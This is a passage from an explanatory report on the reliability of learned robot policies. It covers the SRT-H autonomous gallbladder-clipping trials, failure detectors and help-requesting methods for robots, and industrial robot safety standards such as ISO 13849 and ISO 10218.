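| Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to go from 20% to 1% | Starting from 400 hours | Time for 10,000 robots working 4 hours a day |
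|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 400 times as much | 160,000 hours | 4 days |
| 10 times as much | About 21,000 times as much | 8.4 million hours | About 7 months |

Even the slower rate looks achievable for a company with 10,000 robots in homes, which helps to explain why 1X wants to sell NEO before it works well. But the calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the same curve continues down to 1% and that a robot learns as much from an hour of working alone as from an hour of careful demonstration. Someone must also label the attempts, and a robot that folds towels all day adds little variety to the data.

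More data also cannot supply information the sensors never recorded. If a glass breaks because the gripper squeezed too hard, thousands more hours of video may teach the policy to handle glasses cautiously, but they would not show how hard the gripper was squeezing. For wet, fragile or hidden objects, the sceptics therefore seem more likely to be right, and recordings from hands with touch sensors would be the useful data to add.

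## A robot that performs part of a gallbladder operation

Surgeons work on wet, soft and partly hidden tissue, and often cannot undo a mistake. In July 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University nonetheless reported in *Science Robotics* that its robot had completed one phase of gallbladder removal in all eight attempts, without anyone taking over. The team's paper, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), calls this "step-level autonomy". The gallbladders came from dead pigs, and no robot in hospital use works on soft organs with this much independence.

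### The clipping and cutting phase

The gallbladder sits under the liver and stores bile. The cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood, connect it to the rest of the body. A surgeon uncovers both, closes each with clips, cuts between the clips and detaches the gallbladder from the liver. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) lists 11 steps in the robotic operation. SRT-H performs steps 7 to 9, which are clipping the duct, clipping the artery and cutting both.

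*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips and makes one cut on each tube. After each clip or cut, the arm returns to a home position, where a person can load a new clip or change the instrument. These eight returns also count as tasks.

The worst common mistake in this operation is cutting the wrong tube. According to *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023), bile duct injuries occur in thousands of American operations a year, largely because surgeons mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct. To prevent this, surgeons clear away fat and fibrous tissue until they can see both cystic tubes clearly. Hansen and colleagues did this clearing before they recorded any training data, and the robot starts only after the clearing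 is done. The eight trials therefore provide little evidence about whether the robot would avoid this mistake.

### One policy for instructions and one for movements

SRT-H runs on a da Vinci, a robot that surgeons normally control from a console. SRT-H uses two policies, which DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes. Every three seconds, the upper policy takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical area. It outputs the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also outputs a flag for whether the robot needs to correct something and a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right.

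The flag determines which of the two instructions goes to the lower policy. The lower policy uses that instruction, along with images from the endoscope and a small camera on each instrument, to produce about two seconds of movement.

If the clip applier is about to close around both tubes, the upper policy sets the flag and sends a correction, and the lower policy shifts the instrument. Once the position looks right, the upper policy clears the flag and the robot goes back to placing the clip. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), has videos of the robot recovering from this error, from overshooting a tube and from missing the gallbladder with its grasper. Because the instructions are in plain language, a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

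The training data consists of about 18,300 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, roughly 20 hours in all. About 5,200 of them begin with an instrument deliberately misplaced and show how to recover. Demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong don't show this, which is also a problem for laundry-folding robots. The recovery demonstrations fill that gap, but someone has to guess in advance which mistakes the robot will make.

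A gallbladder can be cut only once, so the team used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. Only the last recording of each task included a real clip or cut. This let the team record an average of about 540 demonstrations per gallbladder.

Hansen and colleagues write that the demonstrators were two non-clinical research assistants trained by a surgical resident, although Axel Krieger, who leads the research, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the method lets a network learn from watching expert surgeons. One of the assistants worked on 31 of the 34 gallbladders, so the policy has mostly learned one person's technique. Training data would be cheaper to collect if surgeons did not have to record it.

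### Eight trials

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Gallbladders, none of them in the training data | 8 |
| Gallbladders on which the robot completed all 17 tasks | 8 |
| Times a person corrected the robot or took over | 0 |
| Errors the robot corrected itself | About 6 per gallbladder |
| Pauses for a person to load a clip or change an instrument | About 7 per gallbladder, going by the task list |
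| Time compared with one surgeon | Nearly 41% longer |

Kim and colleagues describe the robot as working "without human intervention", but they do not count reloading, which a nurse would do in an ordinary robotic operation. The robot could not have continued without being reloaded, so each reload is an intervention in the sense used above. Reloads are predictable, though, and require no surgical judgement.

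The upper policy chose the right next task 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. If the robot had only one attempt at each of 17 tasks, and each attempt had a 97% chance of success, it would complete about 60% of operations, and it would complete eight in a row less than 2% of the time. The robot did much better because the upper policy chooses again every three seconds. A badly aimed clip applier does no harm until it closes, so the policy has time to correct it, but it cannot undo a cut in the wrong place.

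The comparison with a surgeon is weak evidence about speed. It involved one surgeon, and the team modified the robot's instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting. Krieger also said the team ran the robot slowly so that people could step in. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother than the surgeon's, but the trial could not show whether this would benefit a patient.

The team also tested four reduced versions of the system. One had no corrective instructions, one had no instrument cameras, and one had an upper policy without the extra training on language corrections from actual runs. The fourth used a single policy instead of two levels. Kim and colleagues concluded that having two levels made the robot better at recovering from poor positions. The test without cameras matters in practice because, according to ZME Science, the current cameras are too bulky for the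 small ports used in keyhole surgery.

The robot succeeded in all eight operations, but eight is too few to estimate its failure rate precisely. With the exact zero-failure bound, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. Counting the 48 clips separately doesn't lower this limit, because it gives an upper limit of about 6% per clip, which again comes to 31% over the six clips in an operation.

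Surgeons set a far higher standard than that. More than 750,000 Americans have their gallbladders removed each year. If the "thousands" of bile duct injuries means 3,000, for example, the injury rate is about 0.4%. A robot would have to complete about 750 operations without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 0.4%.

### What removed tissue leaves out

A dead pig's gallbladder does not bleed or move with each breath. In a patient, blood can cover both tubes within seconds, and smoke from electrical cutting or condensation on the lens can hide them. The team tried red dye as a substitute for blood, and the robot still performed well although it had not trained on tissue that looked like this. The dye was a useful test of whether an unfamiliar colour confuses the policy, but not of how the robot performs when blood keeps flowing over the spot where the next clip should go.

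For the training recordings, a third robot arm held the tissue upright and still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking. The team excluded about 10% of the gallbladders because the duct and artery crossed or the artery branched. Leaving out the hardest cases raises the measured success rate, as it does for warehouse arms. A warehouse arm can pass a difficult parcel to a person before touching it, but a surgeon may discover a branching artery only halfway through the operation.

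Disease adds more variation. People usually have their gallbladders removed because of inflammation or infection, which can thicken the tissue and make it stick to whatever is next to it. Krieger said the variation in the trials was between healthy pigs.

Stopping is also a poor response to some surgical emergencies. A robot that stops between placing two clips probably does no harm if a surgeon is at the console. But if an artery is bleeding, someone has to close it at once, perhaps by opening the abdomen, which is a different operation that SRT-H has not been trained to do.

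### Tests in living animals

Krieger said in July 2025 that the next step was live pigs, followed by a first study in people. Other autonomous robots have already operated on living animals. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, stitched intestines together in four live pigs in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that its AI system held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. MedTech Spectrum's headline calls this work a "clinical validation", although the system ran in a supervised mode and was tested on an animal.

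The most ambitious of these tests was in South Korea. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 849 recordings of appendix removals in four live rabbits. The surgeon used ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with sensors, so collecting the data didn't require teleoperating a robot. The policy then controlled two robot arms that operated on four other rabbits, using an electrosurgical tool that cuts tissue by heating it.

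The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In each, it grasped the appendix, lifted it, approached with the second instrument and cut, in 15 to 34 seconds and without the surgeon touching the arms' controls. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position and a joint-limit check stopped it before the policy could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later with no visible abnormality.

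The surgeon pressed a key to indicate which of the four phases the policy was in. Yee and colleagues had built an automatic phase predictor, but in the live animals it matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Wrong phases had greatly reduced the policy's success in simulation. With the correct phase, the policy got as far as closing its instrument on the tissue without a safety violation in 81% of simulated runs, compared with 25% when a predictor trained on the demonstration videos set the phase.

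SRT-H decided by itself what to do next, but it operated on dead tissue that people had prepared. The rabbit robot cut living tissue, with a surgeon deciding when to move on to each phase. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy.

News reports do not always make clear whether a robot is operating autonomously or under remote control. In July 2026, a humanoid nicknamed Surgie removed a pig's gallbladder while surgeons controlled it remotely (Shi, 2026, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*). The operation tested a cheaper or more flexible body for teleoperation, not autonomy.

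### What approved robots do by themselves

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and sorted 49 robots into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
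| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out after approval | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little human help | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without people | 0 |

Of the three Level 3 robots, one prepares bone for hip and knee implants, one positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. The bone robot, TSolution One, follows a plan that software designs for the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor while it mills the bone. AquaBeam, a Level 2 robot, follows a map completed beforehand to remove prostate tissue with a jet of water.

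Most of these tasks are easier to plan than gallbladder surgery. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan based on a scan is still correct when cutting begins. Soft tissue changes shape as soon as an instrument pulls on it.

Reviewers use different autonomy scales, so similar robots can get different level numbers. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. Lee and colleagues put teleoperated robots at Level 1, but *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. ZME Science puts SRT-H at Level 4, which seems high for a robot that performs three of 11 steps.

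For every Level 2 and 3 robot in Lee and colleagues' review, the surgeon reviews the automated actions or plans and decides which ones the robot should carry out. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that the surgeon has direct and continuous control. That description fits a da Vinci well but fits a bone-milling robot rather badly, because the surgeon watches the bone-milling robot instead of steering it.

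Krieger also wants "always surgeon supervision" for systems like SRT-H. He argues that watching a robot do part of an operation would help surgeons, who face a growing caseload and get tired late in the day. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Watching may well be less tiring than operating, but it still occupies one surgeon per patient. The robot would relieve the shortage only if it made operations much faster or if one surgeon could safely supervise several operations at once. Neither has yet been demonstrated with SRT-H.

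Automating smaller tasks may save labour sooner. Krieger mentions a camera system, recently approved by the FDA, that follows the operation by itself, and he expects suction and holding tissue to be automated next. An assistant does these jobs in much keyhole surgery, so automating them could free the assistant even while the surgeon stays at the controls.

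## Whether a robot can tell that it needs help

A surgeon watching SRT-H can step in even if the robot has not detected a problem, but a person on call hears only about problems the robot detects. Waymo's cars sent no request for help when they drove into lanes that their software had not recognised as closed.

Some trouble is easy to detect. The Perseverance rover stops when its tilt or wheel slip, both measured by its sensors and cameras, passes a limit. A robot arm has no similar measurement to show that it has folded a collar face down or packed the wrong item.

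### Three reasons to need help

A robot may not know what the person wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot may see both clearly, but the instruction is ambiguous, and the metal bowl could start a fire. The robot could find out which bowl the person means by asking, which more practice at lifting bowls would not teach it.

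A robot may also meet a situation unlike its training data, such as a new lamp, a cluttered table or an oddly shaped box. This is only a weak sign that it needs help, because a policy often copes with unfamiliar things and can fail in scenes it has seen many times.

A robot may also fail without detecting it. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, shows two simulated robots that missed the object they were meant to grasp and then went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. The instruction was clear, so a robot that asks only about unclear instructions would not have asked for help.

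### Asking about an unclear instruction

Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, deals with unclear instructions. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. Language models can be confident and wrong, so KnowNo uses examples to work out how much confidence is enough. The technique is called conformal prediction. If the user wants the right action in 85% of cases, it works roughly like this:

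1. Engineers collect 400 calibration examples, which are scenes and instructions of the kind the robot will meet, and mark the correct option in each.
2. They note how much confidence the model gave to each correct option and sort these 400 numbers from highest to lowest.
3. They take the 341st number as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.12.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.12. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

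With the two bowls, the model might give 0.48 to the plastic one and 0.41 to the metal one. Both pass the cutoff, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might give that option 0.93 and the rest almost nothing, and the robot would go ahead.

The number 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up. If the new scene comes from the same source as the examples, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the top 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. In those cases the correct option is in the set, and either the robot carries it out or the person picks it. (KnowNo actually uses a slightly stricter cutoff, to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

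This reasoning holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable. With a worse model, more options stay above the cutoff, so the system asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in a test without a real robot, the system asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%, while the share of correct plans stayed the same.

The guarantee holds only if the new scenes come from the same source as the examples, so a guarantee based on 400 examples from one kitchen doesn't extend to another. It is also an average, so a robot could be right 95% of the time on easy instructions and 50% on hard ones and still meet its target. In the 15% of cases the guarantee doesn't cover, the set may contain a single wrong option, which the robot carries out without asking for help.

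The 2023 tests on real robots show how much help the method needed.

| Robot and job | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Completed with no help | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials |

The plans met their targets, and asking for help greatly raised the completion rate. But the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and a robot that asks in two trials out of three saves its supervisor little attention. In the kitchen, about one correct plan in eight still ended in failure. The guarantee assumes that the robot identifies the objects correctly and can carry out the plan it chose, and KnowNo checks neither assumption.

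### Watching a policy at work

More recent research has focused on that gap by building detectors that monitor a robot's policy as it runs and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing. These detectors use three main kinds of evidence.

A vision-language model can watch the robot's camera images and judge whether the task is progressing. It can also describe what went wrong, which helps the person who responds. But Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *FailureSpot* that such a model usually recognises a failure only once it is visible. By then, an alarm helps only if the mistake can be undone. They also note that querying a large model at every step takes a lot of computing.

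Other detectors use the policy's internal features, the numbers its neural network computes as it turns pictures into movements. *SAFE* trains a small second network on these features, using attempts that people have marked as successes or failures. This network produces a failure score at every step and adds less than 1% to the policy's computing time. In some simulated tests, the features of failing attempts at different tasks fell into the same region, which suggested that one detector could work for many tasks.

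This way of training marks every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the moments when nothing was wrong, and Ma and colleagues found that the alarms then come too early or too late. They had people mark when things went wrong, but only in the attempts that were hardest for their detector to classify. To get the detector started, they used signs in the robot's commands, such as freezing, wild movements, or a new plan that contradicts the last one.

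The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among the movements a policy proposes. Many policies start from random numbers, so engineers can generate several movements from the same picture and compare them. Some disagreement is harmless, since a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or the right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether the movements fall into a few clear groups or scatter. The method also measures how unfamiliar the camera picture is, and by default raises an alarm only if scatter and unfamiliarity have both been high for a while.

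They tested this on five tasks. Three were simulated. In the other two, real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. Many attempts included a change, such as blocks of a different size.

| When the alarm goes off | Failures caught | False alarms on successes | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures high, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
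| Both measures high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |
| Either measure high, sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% of the time limit |

The detector in the bottom row catches every failure because it flags nearly every attempt, almost as soon as the robot starts to move. The other two rows show that catching more failures, and catching them earlier, means accepting more false alarms.

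Römer and colleagues set their thresholds with conformal prediction or a simpler related method. They record the scores of successful attempts and place the threshold so that nearly all of them fall below it. This can limit false alarms, but it gives no guarantee about how many failures will be missed, because the calibration data contains no failures. The limit on false alarms also holds only in conditions similar to those of the recorded attempts. The stricter thresholds were meant to raise false alarms on 1% to 10% of successes but raised them on 16%, presumably because the objects had changed.

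### Detection on unfamiliar tasks

A robot most needs a failure detector on tasks it has not practised, and this is where detectors are weakest. *SAFE* tested a real arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and kept three out of the detector's training. The paper's main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score from the detector than a randomly chosen success, where 50% is guessing. The best version averaged 78% on unfamiliar simulated tasks, but no method the paper tested exceeded 64% on the unfamiliar real ones. The features of successes and failures were not clearly separated on the real arm, perhaps because its tasks and the ways they failed were more varied.

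The most recent of these studies, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake. The team trained its detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, so that it would learn the warning signs. The table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%.

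| Test | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated household tasks, three held out | 75% | 48% |
| Simulated tasks with a whole skill held out | 68% | 39% |
| Eight real tasks, one held out | 48% | 26% |

Raising alarms at random would score at most 20% on this measure. VLA-TuG was therefore only slightly better than chance on an unfamiliar real task, although no other method in the comparison did better.

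VLA-TuG's calibration is more of an advance. It uses failures as well as successes, so it can limit both false alarms and missed failures. If the data cannot support both limits, it gives no threshold, which is useful to know before a robot is deployed. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the limit. When it gave a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the older calibration methods.

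Small changes can also mislead a detector on familiar tasks. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate a detector like the one in *SAFE*. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are genuine.

| Policy on a real arm | Original detector | With the added data | Alarm on every attempt |
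|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The added data improved the detector for both policies, but for π0 it still scored worse than an alarm that goes off every time. A constant alarm scores well here because most attempts failed (about 58% for π0, calculated from the constant alarm's score of 0.73), but it would be useless for a robot that usually succeeds.

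### Why most calls can be false alarms

Suppose a robot fails at 20 of 1,000 tasks, and its detector catches 90% of the failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the successes. That is much better than any result in Römer and colleagues' table.

| | Tasks | Calls for help | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Successes | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 933 |

Of the 67 calls, 49 are needless, so only 27% are genuine. The detector is accurate, but there are 49 times as many successes as failures, and a small share of a large number outweighs a large share of a small one. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. If π is the share of tasks that fail, T the share of failures caught and F the share of successes that trigger an alarm, then

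P(failure | alarm) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

As the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If the robot fails only twice in 1,000 tasks, the same detector raises about 52 alarms, and fewer than two are genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because they include so many failures. The real-robot data in *SAFE* has 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. With that mix, about 95% of the example detector's alarms would be for real failures.

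At the rates Römer and colleagues measured, the robot with 20 failures would call for help about 361 times with the sensitive thresholds and 171 times with the stricter ones. It might call less often in a steady workplace, since their tests included deliberate changes. Still, a person who finds nothing wrong on most calls may start to dismiss them without checking properly, and then miss some real failures.

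### What should follow an alarm

The robot first has to reach a safe stop. An arm above a table may only need to hold still. If it is holding a full cup, it should put the cup down before stopping, but it may be unable to if the problem is with its grip.

After an alarm, the robot can try again by itself if the mistake is reversible. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrate this with a real arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom. The alarm paused the policy, a correction turned the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the policy resumed and grasped it. The demonstration gives no success rate, but automatic retries would make false alarms matter much less, since a needless pause would take a few seconds of the robot's time and none of a person's.

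Retries need a limit, or the robot may repeat the same error all day. He and colleagues propose measuring both how long a robot takes to recover from a fault and how often the fault returns soon afterward.

If a retry fails or would be dangerous, a person has to take over. That person hasn't seen what happened and must work out what the robot was doing, what went wrong and what is safe to touch. The experiments above give little evidence of how long this takes. Ren and colleagues assumed a helper who always answers correctly, and the detector studies scored the alarms without anyone on call to answer them. Waymo's claim of advice within seconds applies only to narrow questions.

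A person almost certainly cannot prevent a mistake that is about to happen. In the simulated tests of VLA-TuG, the detector gave a new score every 0.4 seconds, so an alarm one step before a mistake leaves 0.4 seconds to act. At the delay Waymo reports for its overseas centres, sending a message and receiving a reply would take half a second, not counting the time a person needs to look at the picture.

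The time a person needs to understand the scene also limits how many robots they can help. Suppose the robot in the example does 100 tasks an hour, and fixing a genuine failure takes two and a half minutes once the person knows what happened.

| Time to understand each call | Most robots per person, no false alarms | Most robots per person, 49 needless calls in 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 11 | 7 |
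| 2 minutes | 7 | 3 |

False alarms and a person's slowness to understand the robot's situation make each other worse, because the person has to study the scene before they can tell that nothing is wrong.

A good request for help can shorten the time a person needs to give it. KnowNo puts its remaining options into a question, so the person only has to choose, and Waymo's human agents can rewind the video. VLA-TuG picks the likely type of failure, such as a bad grasp or no progress, from a list of ten. On real tasks it had seen before, its first guess was far better than always picking the most common type, but on an unfamiliar one it was only 8% better.

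Kolhar argues that a robot that learns from human corrections should be tested separately on whether it correctly identifies when it is unsure and whether it learns from the corrections safely and accurately. Engineers would also have to repeat the first test after each round of learning, because training changes the policy's internal features, and a detector that reads those features may stop working. Retraining the detector VLA-TuG takes about seven seconds on one graphics card, but collecting enough new failures to check that it still catches them takes much longer.

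## What safety rules require

The failure detectors described above miss some failures or raise alarms on almost every attempt, so they are a poor basis for protecting people. Engineers rely instead on safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limiter, that each do one simple job and very rarely fail at it. Most safety rules for robots concern these functions and have little to do with how well the robot folds or packs.

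### How engineers argue that a machine is safe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a machinery law that applies from January 2027, sets out the usual procedure. The maker of an arm that packs boxes beside a walkway might follow it like this:

1. Determine the machine's limits, including predictable misuse. The arm packs boxes of up to 5 kilograms, and sooner or later someone will reach in to straighten one.
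2. Identify the hazards. The arm could strike a person, crush a hand against the table or drop a box.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability.
4. Decide which risks need reducing.
5. Eliminate those hazards or reduce the risks.

In the last step, the maker must first try to remove the hazard through design, for instance with weaker motors or rounded edges. It may then add protective measures, such as a fence, against the risks that remain. Warnings and training come last, so a "keep clear" sign cannot replace a fence that the maker could have fitted.

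Some protective measures rely on a device, such as a sensor that stops a robot's arm when someone approaches, and work only if it responds correctly. The maker has to show how rarely that safety function fails.

### Failures per hour

ISO 13849-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sorts safety functions into five performance levels. The level depends partly on the average rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to protect anyone.

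| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in this many years of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

A robot that handles 100 items an hour with a 99% success rate fails once an hour on average. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Most failed tasks hurt nobody, so the two figures measure different things. But if this robot's policy were all that protected people from the arm, meeting level d would require fewer than one in a million of its task failures to be dangerous.

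Nobody runs a stop circuit for a thousand years to check it. Engineers calculate its failure rate from data on its components and from how they connect. Suppose a circuit has two channels, either of which can stop the robot. Each fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a self-test finds a failed channel within an hour. If the channels fail independently, the rate at which both are out of action together is about

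2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

In practice, heat or a faulty power supply can disable both channels at once. If 2% of failures affect both channels, the rate at which both fail rises a thousandfold, to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still within the range for performance level d.

### Why a learned policy is hard to qualify

This calculation does not work for a learned policy. A relay wears out at a rate its manufacturer can measure, but a neural network fails on particular scenes, and nobody has a list of them. A second copy of the network adds almost no protection, because it would make the same mistake on the same image.

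The remaining option is to test the policy. By the 3/T rule from the first section, it would have to run for three million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one per million hours. This would take a single robot about 342 years, or a fleet of 1,000 robots 125 days of continuous work. The policy could not change during the test, and the earlier hours would count for little after any retraining. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* raises the same concern about fleet-wide updates, which may invalidate an earlier safety case.

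Designers therefore usually keep the policy out of the safety function. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, by Ando of Panasonic, recommends treating the policy's output as a proposal. Each proposal would state its limits on speed and force, and might expire after 500 milliseconds so that the robot does not act on outdated information. Separate software would approve, change or reject each proposal, and a controller on the robot would keep final authority to stop it. The paper gives no test results for this design, but independent stops are well established in industrial robotics.

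### Fences, distance and limited force

A fence is the simplest way to protect people from a robot with an unreliable control policy. Amazon's Vulcan works in an area without people, so a bad movement should not injure anyone, though it may break a product. Opening the gate triggers a switch that stops the robot.

Fences do not protect workers who have to go inside them. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots that struck a worker, and many of those accidents happened during maintenance. A robot that often needs help can therefore be more dangerous as well as more expensive, because each jam gives workers a reason to go inside the fence.

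Without a fence, designers can use speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. The required distance has to cover how far both can move before the robot is at rest:

distance = v × (r + b) + a × r + a × b/2 + m

Here v is the person's walking speed and a is the robot arm's speed towards them. The system takes r seconds to react, the robot arm then brakes steadily for b seconds, and m is a margin for measurement errors and the person's outstretched arm. The following example uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

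| | Fast arm | Slow arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm speed | 2 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Braking time | 0.3 s | 0.04 s |
| Distance the person covers | 0.64 m | 0.22 m |
| Distance the arm covers | 0.50 m | 0.03 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | 1.34 m | 0.45 m |

A robot that slows down can keep working when a person is much closer, but on a busy walkway it may spend most of its day at low speed.

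Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people, but only gently. The limits differ for a blow that pushes an arm aside and a grip that traps a hand against a table, where the person cannot move away. They also cover pressure, because a force that is harmless from a padded elbow can cut someone if it comes from a sharp edge, such as a knife the robot is holding.

### One stop, step by step

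Suppose someone walks towards the fast arm in the table while its policy is packing a box.

1. A laser scanner near the floor detects a leg 1.34 metres away. It does not have to recognise a person, because any object inside the set distance triggers a stop.
2. The scanner switches off two electrical signals that it otherwise sends continuously. A cut cable or a dead scanner would also end the signals, so these faults stop the robot too.
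3. The safety controller, a separate computer with a short fixed program, loses the signals and orders a stop. The policy may still be sending movements, but the motor drives no longer obey them. By now, 0.1 seconds have passed.
4. The motors brake the arm while the controller checks that it is slowing fast enough. If it were not, the controller would cut the power and spring-loaded brakes would clamp the joints.
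5. After 0.4 seconds, the arm is still, with about 20 centimetres to spare.
6. The person walks away and the arm resumes work.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stop if this creates no danger. If a person might be standing inside the fence where no sensor can detect them, somebody has to check that the area is clear and press a reset button before the machine restarts. In that case, a robot that often stops for passers-by may need many interventions even if its policy never makes a mistake.

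### What changed in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation with its tools, fences and sensors. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, replacing the 2011 editions.

The old edition required level d, with a structure that tolerates single faults, for nearly every safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that Part 2 now gives each function its own default level. Designers can choose a different level, but must then carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

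| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops everything hazardous when a person presses a button | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the robot when a device such as a scanner triggers it | d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when a worker near the robot lets go of a hand-held switch | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less | d |

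The emergency stop probably has the lower default because it is a backup, while a protective stop may have to work every time someone walks past.

Part 1 now also separates robots into two classes. Class I robots are so weak that they pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only level b. All others are Class II and must meet the usual, stricter requirements. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new edition also specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot and includes cybersecurity requirements. The rules for working near people, including the force and pressure limits, used to be in a separate document and are now part of the standard.

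On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its old Machinery Directive. A maker that follows them can therefore presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standards cover.

Many of the robots described in this report fall outside ISO 10218. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 does not cover medical robots, consumer products or service robots in places open to the public. Surgical robots instead need approval from medical regulators.

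### Robots that fall when the power is off

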